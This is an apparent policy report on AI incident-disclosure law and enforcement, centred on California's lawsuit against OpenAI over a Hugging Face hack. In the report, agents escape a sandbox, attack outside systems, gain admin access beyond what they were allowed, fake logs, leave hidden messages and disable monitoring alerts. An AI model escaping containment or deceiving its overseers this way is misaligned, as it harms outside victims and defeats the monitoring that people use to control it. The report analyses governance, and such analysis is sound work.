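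Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court let local governments use it to make former lead-paint manufacturers pay for cleaning up old houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids. California's precedent helps Bonta, but he would still have to persuade a judge that nuisance law covers software testing as it does lead paint.

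Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to install monitoring systems and use secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

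Bonta did not bring either claim under SB 53. He could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows him to treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. But he seeks $2,500 penalties under that older law, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

The limits of SB 53 make this choice understandable. Its definitions are so narrow that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. Bonta could have used the law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk only by connecting OpenAI's statements to a danger that met the casualty or damage threshold. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. In this respect, the case supports the argument for courts, because a general law let the state act on an incident that its disclosure statute may not cover.

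### More than 80 losses of control

The suit has already produced some disclosure. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report most of these events, and any reports it made under that law would have been confidential.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI itself reported these incidents and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Discovery could settle how many resembled the Hugging Face attack, because the state can demand the records of each incident and question the people who handled it.

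OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees. Myrow reports that its complaint cites an OpenAI agent's June hack of an Australian government health statistics portal. Bonta also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

In its fullest reply, OpenAI argued that the state appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Those reports weaken the charge of general secrecy, but they don't answer the narrower allegation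 that OpenAI withheld details of other incidents.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could lead to a court order for better monitoring, or to "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery. But OpenAI might agree to better monitoring in an early settlement, partly to avoid discovery, and the public might then learn little more about the 80 events.

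### Other states and private plaintiffs

Other states had begun preparing for possible lawsuits before California sued. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way" to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also asked the company to protect employees who reported wrongdoing and to stop the tests that led to the attack until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

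The letter may have obliged OpenAI to keep relevant evidence even though it was not a court order, because US courts expect a company to do so once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. After 15 attorneys general had written to it, OpenAI could hardly claim that it could not have foreseen one. Alabama, one of the 15, then issued its own subpoena, which its attorney general announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

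In other suits, states claim that ChatGPT hurts children, gives adults dangerous medical advice, and coaches people to kill themselves or harm others. At least eight states had sued OpenAI by November, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June. Its complaint of more than 80 pages has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*.

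The accusation about internal warnings matters most for disclosure. SB 53 does not require a company to publish an employee's objection to releasing a model. If Florida's case reaches discovery, the state can ask for such objections. But these suits mostly concern harm to ordinary users, so they may reveal little about biological weapons or the theft of model weights.

### The tobacco documents

Lawsuits have forced lasting disclosure on a whole industry before. In August 1994, Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the major tobacco companies for deceiving the public about smoking. Over the next few years, the companies had to turn over about 35 million pages of records in discovery. They tried to withhold many of the most damaging documents as confidential communications with their lawyers. The judge ordered them to hand over about 39,000 of these, ruling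 that they had used their lawyers to further a fraud.

The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion, just as the case was about to go to the jury. The settlement required them to keep the documents open to the public in depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. In November 1998, a wider settlement with 46 states required the four largest manufacturers to post their documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, later built a permanent archive that now holds more than 14 million documents.

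The archive shows that discovery can uncover information that the drafters of a reporting statute might not know to require. A legislator drafting a disclosure law in 1994 would have had to guess what the tobacco companies were hiding, while Minnesota's lawyers could read the files, notice names and projects they had never heard of, and ask for more. Lawyers suing an AI developer could do the same with its internal messages about a model that misbehaved in tests.

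But researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by 1950, almost half a century before the settlements produced the archive. Minnesota also had large, measurable losses from treating sick smokers, so the companies had a lot of money at stake. The plaintiffs used that pressure to get the documents published as well. A state suing an AI developer over an attack that injured nobody would have less to bargain with.

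### What courts can't do alone

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable for ordinary harms, because the compensation and evidence still help people afterwards, but not for a catastrophe. Bonta's supporters can answer that the state sued four months after an incident in which nobody reported injuries, and that a judge can order a company to end a nuisance before it does worse damage. That is a fair reply for dangers that come with a warning, but if OpenAI's agents had done something irreversible the first time they escaped, a court would have had no earlier incident to act on.

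A judgment also binds only the companies in the case. This is part of OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out, since an order to improve its monitoring would not apply to its competitors. Myrow suggests that such an order could still send a signal to rivals, but its legal effect would be weaker, because a California trial court's decision does not bind other judges. Only a published appellate decision would, and there will be no appeal if the parties settle. In the tobacco litigation, the states avoided this problem by settling with the four largest companies together, and dozens of smaller manufacturers joined later. A similar agreement is imaginable with so few frontier developers, but the states would first need credible claims against all of them.

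Much of what discovery uncovers may stay secret. Companies routinely ask for protective orders, which stop the other side from sharing documents, and AI developers have better reasons than most to ask, because logs of a cyberattack might teach others how to repeat it. Under California's court rules, a judge can generally seal a document in the court record only after finding an interest that outweighs the public's right to see it, and must seal no more than necessary. The rules do less to make public the documents that the parties exchange but never file, so the public depends on the plaintiff to insist on publication, as Minnesota did.

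The risk that companies will write less down is harder to deal with. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco sanctioned Google for failing to preserve employees' chats during litigation over its app store. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, found through interviews that lawyers handling data breaches often tell investigators not to put recommendations in writing, or not to write a final report at all, because a plaintiff might obtain the documents. A developer could treat the investigation of an escaped AI agent the same way, and its own engineers would then learn less from the escape.

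Lawsuits may also discourage developers from publishing voluntarily. The Associated Press notes that Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports against it. He cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later paper in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that not publishing such findings is safer.

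Courts can partly address this. Judges can punish the destruction of evidence, and a company that avoids testing can still be liable for a risk it should have discovered. But a judge can't order a company to produce a report it never wrote, so it helps plaintiffs if a statute requires one. Later plaintiffs will already be able to request the risk summaries and unredacted originals that SB 53 requires. A law that also required a written investigation after every loss of control would help them more, and it would remove much of the advantage a company now gains by keeping quiet.

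## How fast each route creates a duty and updates it

A state that wanted to require those written investigations would have to wait for the duty to become binding, and then for someone to fix whatever the first version missed. For AI developers, the first wait has ranged from about three months to more than four years. In California, the second wait was still going on in December 2026, more than four months after the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53.

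### From proposal to binding duty

The table shows the first wait for each route. The FTC and California's Attorney General acted without a new law, so their waits start on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

| Route | Clock starts | Duty binds | Time taken | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of the bill, 7 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months | All frontier developers |
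| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction of the bill, March 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months | Frontier developers active in New York |
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 to the first possible fine | All providers on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduction of the bill, 23 July 2026 | Not in force | 4 months by 1 December 2026, still running | Nobody yet |
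| Commerce Department's survey | Biden's order, 30 October 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 88 days | Companies the department had identified |
| FTC's document demands | Disclosure of the attack, 16 July 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 90 days | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Disclosure of the attack, 16 July 2026 | No court order yet | 123 days to filing, still running | OpenAI, if the state wins |

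Federal agencies using existing powers were fastest, though the 90-day figure for the FTC is rough because the agency has not said what prompted its inquiry. But the duties differ greatly in whom they bind and for how long. An FTC demand binds only the company that receives it, and only until it answers. SB 53 binds every frontier developer, including future ones, for as long as the law stands. California's suit could bind only OpenAI, and a court may take years to rule. Bonta's subpoena in September created a duty sooner, but also for only one company.

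The starting dates also affect the comparison. Counting from February 2024, when Wiener introduced his earlier bill, SB 1047, California took 23 months to create its first duty. But he added most of SB 53's disclosure requirements only in July 2025, and they became binding law less than six months later. The EU's figure similarly overstates the delay, because the Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament voted for such duties in June 2023, about 26 months before the final version applied.

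Legislators used only part of this time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about three months after its introduction. Governor Hochul took another six months to sign it, and companies then had a year to prepare.

Congress has been slower. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026, then split it up because a single bill could have gone to eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven of the resulting bills in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Even after enactment, large developers would have another year to publish frameworks.

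### How long regulators take to write rules

Leaving the details to a regulator may shorten the debate in the legislature, but the regulator then needs time to write them. In a 2009 audit of federal rulemaking, the Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The sample is small and fairly old. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, was more optimistic, finding that the Interior Department could still issue many rules fairly quickly between 1950 and 1990. But most agency rules are routine, and a first rule on AI disclosure would be new and contested. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, about an eighth of the average in the audit.

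The closest cautionary example comes from cybersecurity. In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Ten months later, on 15 March 2022, President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act was meant to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty for companies to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

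Congress wrote those deadlines into the statute but left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies were "covered entities" and which events were "covered cyber incidents". No company would have to report until CISA's final rule took effect.

CISA published a draft of its cyber incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, its parent department. CISA then missed its September 2026 target too. It sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final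 Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, nearly five years after Biden signed the law requiring the rule.

The definitions caused much of the difficulty. CISA estimated that its draft would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, and industry and members of Congress objected that this was too many. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that the agency had based its coverage on descriptions in older sector plans. Many of these dated from 2015, and they were not written to decide who should be regulated.

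Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, expects the same problem with AI. Her paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework uses the phrase "critical safety incident", and Khan notes that four years after CIRCIA passed, the government still had not settled which incidents that law covers. She also warns that Congress could displace state laws immediately while the federal standards meant to replace them took years to write. Developers might then temporarily have to disclose less than they do now.

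A rule for frontier developers should be easier to write in one respect, since it would cover perhaps 15 companies, but loss of control may be harder to define than a network intrusion. CIRCIA's delay was so damaging because Congress postponed the whole duty until the rule was in place. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by listing the reportable events in its text. The AI Incident Reporting Act would leave the thresholds to the Commerce Department, which could delay the duty in the same way unless Congress included default thresholds that applied until the department set its own.

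### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

California avoided that kind of delay by fully defining a reportable incident in SB 53. The Hugging Face attack tested that definition about six months after the law took effect. Legislators had called timely reports "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks" in findings reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

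- Someone's access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Nobody has reported an injury, and the public accounts describe a break-in at Hugging Face, not a theft of OpenAI's weights.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" requires casualties or damage on a scale that the attack came nowhere near.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" fits the first half of what happened. Without an injury, it doesn't apply.

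The remaining kind of incident requires no harm but has several conditions of its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine them in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a legal think tank.

First, a model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Arnold and Llerena found this arguable in July, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task. Evidence published later makes deception more likely. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

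Second, the deception must happen "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but it had designed the test to measure their hacking skills inside a closed environment, not to find out whether they would deceive the company or attack a stranger. The wording better supports Arnold and Llerena's view that the incident arguably meets this condition.

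Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since the attack caused limited financial loss and came nowhere near causing mass casualties. A prosecutor could answer that hundreds of agents coordinating a real cyberattack without human direction is exactly the sort of warning the law was meant to cover. But OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had no duty to report, and the state agreed. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

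Snow gave that answer 16 days before METR published its findings on the attack. This shows a basic fault in the definition. To decide whether the law requires a report, a developer or an official must already know what an investigation would find out, namely whether a model was deceptive and how much the danger has grown. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce this information instead of requiring it in advance.

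New York's definition is identical to California's, so on the same facts the result under the RAISE Act would have been just as doubtful, had that law been in force. The FRONTIER Act's broader definition would very probably have required OpenAI to report within 72 hours. OpenAI could have argued that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down. That argument would be weak because the agents had left an environment built to contain them and were running on the open internet.

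Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would also have covered the attack, but that is less certain than he suggests. An incident under SB 1047 had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same objection as under SB 53. The version of SB 53 that an Assembly committee approved in July 2025 might have worked better, because it also made a loss of control reportable if it caused property damage. The state would then only have had to argue that hacking a company's servers counts as damaging its property.

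Mission Local reports that by September, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their models, and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

### California's correction so far

When Mission Local asked about the gap, a spokesperson for Newsom replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's update process would not have fixed this gap, because the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations concern which models and developers the law covers, not how it defines an incident.

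Newsom acted outside that process on 18 September, 64 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, when he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. He also asked how to require outside evaluators and an emergency shutdown switch, ideas he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

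The administration published an 85-page report on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards, which developers now write for themselves, and require independent testing during training, development and release. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

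The report recommended widening the range of reportable incidents and cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. It also recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

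The wider definition matters much more than the shorter deadline. If the Legislature only cut the deadline to 48 hours, a developer in OpenAI's position might still not have to file a report. Arnold and Llerena would even give companies longer to report many incidents of this kind, and suggest a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

None of these proposals was law by 1 December, 138 days after the disclosure. Newsom said that day that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could prepare for them. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom would have liked the Legislature to pass the bills in a special session. He had said in late November he was "ready to go", but he wanted legislative leaders to agree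 first, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026).

The new Legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, and Newsom's term ends in early January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will therefore probably decide whether to call a special session. Becerra has promised to "move quickly" and wants changes including "full incident reporting".

When a correction binds developers depends partly on how the Legislature passes it. Most bills from a regular session take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a bill passed in September 2027 would apply from January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. A special session would be faster. Under the state constitution, its ordinary bills take effect on the 91st day after the session ends. Wolffe reports that laws from a special session could apply immediately, which is true of bills that two-thirds of each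 house pass as urgent measures. Bills from a regular session can apply immediately in the same way.

### What a regulator could have changed

If the Legislature had allowed the Office of Emergency Services to add reportable events by regulation, each proposal would normally have needed at least 45 days of public comment, and a separate state agency would then have had 30 working days to review the final text. If the office had published a proposal the day after the August hearing, it could have finished in early November at the soonest. That schedule leaves no time for drafting or for answering comments, so the end of the year is more realistic. An emergency regulation could have applied within weeks, but the office would have had to show that an emergency existed and then follow the normal process to make the change permanent.

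Even at the slower pace, developers would have had to file broader reports by about the time lawmakers were drafting their bills. The power that legislators removed from SB 53 in September 2025 would not have achieved this, because it would have let the Attorney General change who counted as a large developer but not what counted as an incident. A rule-making power helps only if legislators correctly predict which part of the law will go out of date, or write the power broadly enough to cover whichever part does.

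New York has the broader power. DIGIT could propose an extra reporting requirement, take comments for 60 days and adopt the result, probably within about six months. It could also adopt an emergency rule, which New York law initially limits to 90 days. But a company might challenge its authority to go beyond the statute's narrow definition, and a lawsuit would remove much of the time saved. The office also had no full-time staff of its own until September 2026, which would have slowed any response to the July attack.

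A federal regulator would probably take longer, given CISA's experience, and the FRONTIER Act would leave any new kind of reportable event to Congress.

The FTC and Bonta could ask about the attack without first correcting a definition. The White House task force also moved quickly, telling developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately. A week later, the day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published incident-response practices, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Officials could act within days because they were not changing the law, but the practices are voluntary and the task force announced no penalty for failing to disclose.

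### Acting quickly after a shock

Defenders of the legislative route say legislatures can move fast in a crisis. Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and less than eight months later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened financial disclosure for every listed company. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) also supports their case. Congress passed it ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has needed more than four years to write the rule that implements it.

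The Hugging Face attack has had less effect on the law so far. The FRONTIER Act appeared a week after the attack was disclosed, but its sponsors had published most of the ideas in June. The attack clearly changed opinions. In September, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the House Speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Congress had still not passed a disclosure law by December.

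The November elections may make a disclosure bill easier to pass, but Democrats would probably still need Republican votes even after a large victory. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. With those numbers, overriding a Trump veto would take every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract that much support, though he admits the evidence is unclear.

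Others worry that legislators write poor rules when they hurry. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had rushed the corporate governance parts of Sarbanes-Oxley during a panic and ignored research suggesting they would not work. One short section on internal financial controls cost companies far more than expected. In 2007, five years after the law passed, regulators reduced the burden by replacing the auditing standard and issuing new guidance, so Congress did not have to amend the law.

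*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, warns that governments that act too early on AI may lock in policies that don't work, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. SB 53's definition of an incident is therefore especially important, because legislators cannot learn from events that nobody has to report.

However, legislators weakened SB 53 through compromise, not haste. They had time to consider the wording, and between July and September 2025 they narrowed its definition to satisfy opponents. CISA's long delay did not quickly produce an agreed definition either. These two laws suggest that bargaining over scope can do as much harm as speed.

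A rushed correction could require too much. Some of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted may have been trivial. If every escape from a test environment required a full investigation within 48 hours, engineers might spend their time on paperwork while officials searched through minor reports for the serious ones. Companies might also test less to avoid finding anything they had to report.

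Arnold and Llerena's proposal would limit that damage by requiring brief reports on a wide range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, and keeping the heavier duties for a narrower group. If legislators made the wide category too wide, developers would file some unnecessary short notices until someone narrowed it, whereas if they made it too narrow again, the state might not hear about the next loss of control until a victim disclosed it. With so few developers to supervise, the first mistake would do much less harm, so legislators in a hurry should choose the broader definition and let a regulator narrow it later.

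## Expertise and under-enforcement

A broader definition would bring California more incident reports. State staff would have to read them and spot any that were false or incomplete, and someone with legal power would then have to act. Governments have been quicker to create enforcement powers than to hire people who can judge a frontier model. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor any US state had announced a penalty against a frontier developer under the new disclosure laws.

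### Knowing what to ask for

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) explains why disclosure laws appeal to legislators and often disappoint them. It predates all of the current frontier statutes. The mostly Stanford group that wrote it includes Cuéllar, who later co-led California's working group.

A regulator can require disclosure without understanding how models are built, because the company collects the information and officials can demand everything "relevant" or "material". Legislators who would never agree on a ban can also agree that the public should know more. These advantages shrink once an agency wants disclosures it can use. It then has to know what to request, which is difficult when only the companies understand their systems. It also needs auditors or whistleblowers to catch false statements and omissions.

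The US government has struggled to enforce disclosure of its own AI use. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of the AI they used. According to Guha and colleagues, at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory had taken about 30 Stanford students more than a year. Frontier developers have more to lose from candid disclosure than these agencies, which were only describing their own tools to their own government.

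Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can predict a system's effects well enough for a disclosure law to rely on their forecasts. SB 53 requires something close to a forecast in its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a developer calls a risk low and is wrong, the state will struggle to show that the statement was dishonest, especially since the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

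Financial disclosure works better partly because outsiders check it. Analysts turn company accounts into advice for ordinary investors, and shareholders sue over false statements. One study cited in the Stanford essay found that new accounting standards brought benefits mainly in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. Another found that disclosure improved hedge funds' behaviour even without enforcement, because their investors were sophisticated. System cards also have some sophisticated readers, including academics and rival developers. These readers can point out a weak test, but they can't see the test logs, and the new state laws give them no right to sue.

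Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that governments start with a registry and use it to build their expertise. Before offering a frontier model in a country, its developer would confidentially tell the national registry how much computing power and data went into it, which tests the company had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. Staff who saw every developer's answers could notice that one company had found a danger that another had never tested for. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so they would help enforce the registration requirement.

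New York's new registration scheme collects much less information. Companies give DIGIT their contact details and the names of their owners, so it can find them but learns little about their models.

### Staff, money and access

| Body | Staff or money | Evidence it can get | What it can do about a bad disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 budget | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing binding |
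| European AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Documents and models, on demand | Seek fines or restrictions from the Commission |
| DIGIT, New York | First full-time hire in September 2026; fees from large developers | Registrations, incident reports and risk summaries | Enforce some filing duties |
| New York Attorney General | New AI unit, still hiring in November 2026 | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Sue for penalties |
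| Office of Emergency Services, California | Existing emergency agency | Reports that developers or the public send | Nothing binding |
| California Attorney General | Eight lawyers besides Bonta on the OpenAI complaint | Documents and testimony, by subpoena or discovery | Sue for penalties |
| Courts | No AI specialists of their own | Whatever the parties produce | Order disclosure or penalties |

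CAISI is the federal body best placed to judge a safety claim, because it tests frontier models itself. But it depends on agreements with developers, who can stop cooperating if they dislike its questions. It also has little money, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute, which also tests models by agreement, has reported funding of £66 million a year.

The European AI Office has both technical staff and legal power, though many of its employees work on research funding, innovation or other parts of the AI Act. It can also consult a scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio. The panel met on 9 October 2026 to discuss the summer's losses of control, and the office followed the panel's advice when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

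New York's DIGIT will review safety frameworks with an outside research centre at Binghamton, which has $55 million in donations and capital behind it, The Paypers reports. The centre will matter only if its specialists can see more than the frameworks companies publish, and if someone at DIGIT or in the Attorney General's office acts on its findings.

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its official reporting system was not ready when Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* described the law, and companies had to use the contact details on the office's website. The Attorney General has lawyers and subpoena power but no standing right to test a model.

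Judges learn about technical disputes mostly from experts hired by the two sides. They can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. Opposing experts can expose bad arguments, since each has a reason to attack the other's. But a well-funded developer can hire more specialists than a state, and many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

Regulators with better staff would still miss some incidents, because developers often don't know what their own models have done. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. An official who compares a company's report with its internal records would not find an incident that is missing from both. Regulators therefore also need to ask how a developer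 looks for incidents, and sometimes to test the monitoring themselves.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU has moved furthest. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

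The second round shows that a regulator may learn little from the reports it receives. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The Commission did at least have the power to request a full count, and the reports gave it a basis for doing so.

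Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said formal investigations might open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The Commission has two reasons to hesitate before investigating. First, some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models on the market, and the summer's agents were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, but OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge that reading in court. Second, according to Newsit, an investigation could worsen relations with Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

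California has not announced any case under SB 53. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, OpenAI could use its own vague wording as a defence.

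The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says that his department is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. But Bonta used older laws when he sued OpenAI in November, alleging among other things that it had given his investigators very little.

The lack of court cases doesn't prove that nobody is enforcing SB 53. The law was only eleven months old in December, incident reports are confidential, and prosecutors often investigate in private. Senator Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge the law (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). But outsiders can't tell whether companies complied well during the year or nobody checked.

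On 17 November, before New York's RAISE Act took effect, Attorney General Letitia James created the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead her office's enforcement of the law. The unit will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted only to AI, and that the office was still looking for attorneys to staff it.

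The same office had urged AI workers in September to report dangerous or possibly illegal activity. That may be the most useful step so far for a small team, because an employee who knows that a report omits something can save investigators months of work.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and other researchers outside government scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments. The average score was about 52%, and for protecting model weights it was only 17%. This method gives a low score to a company that protects its weights well but doesn't say so, and it could give a high score to one that describes protections it doesn't have. Anyone who scores SB 53 compliance from published frameworks will have the same problem.

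### What a violation costs

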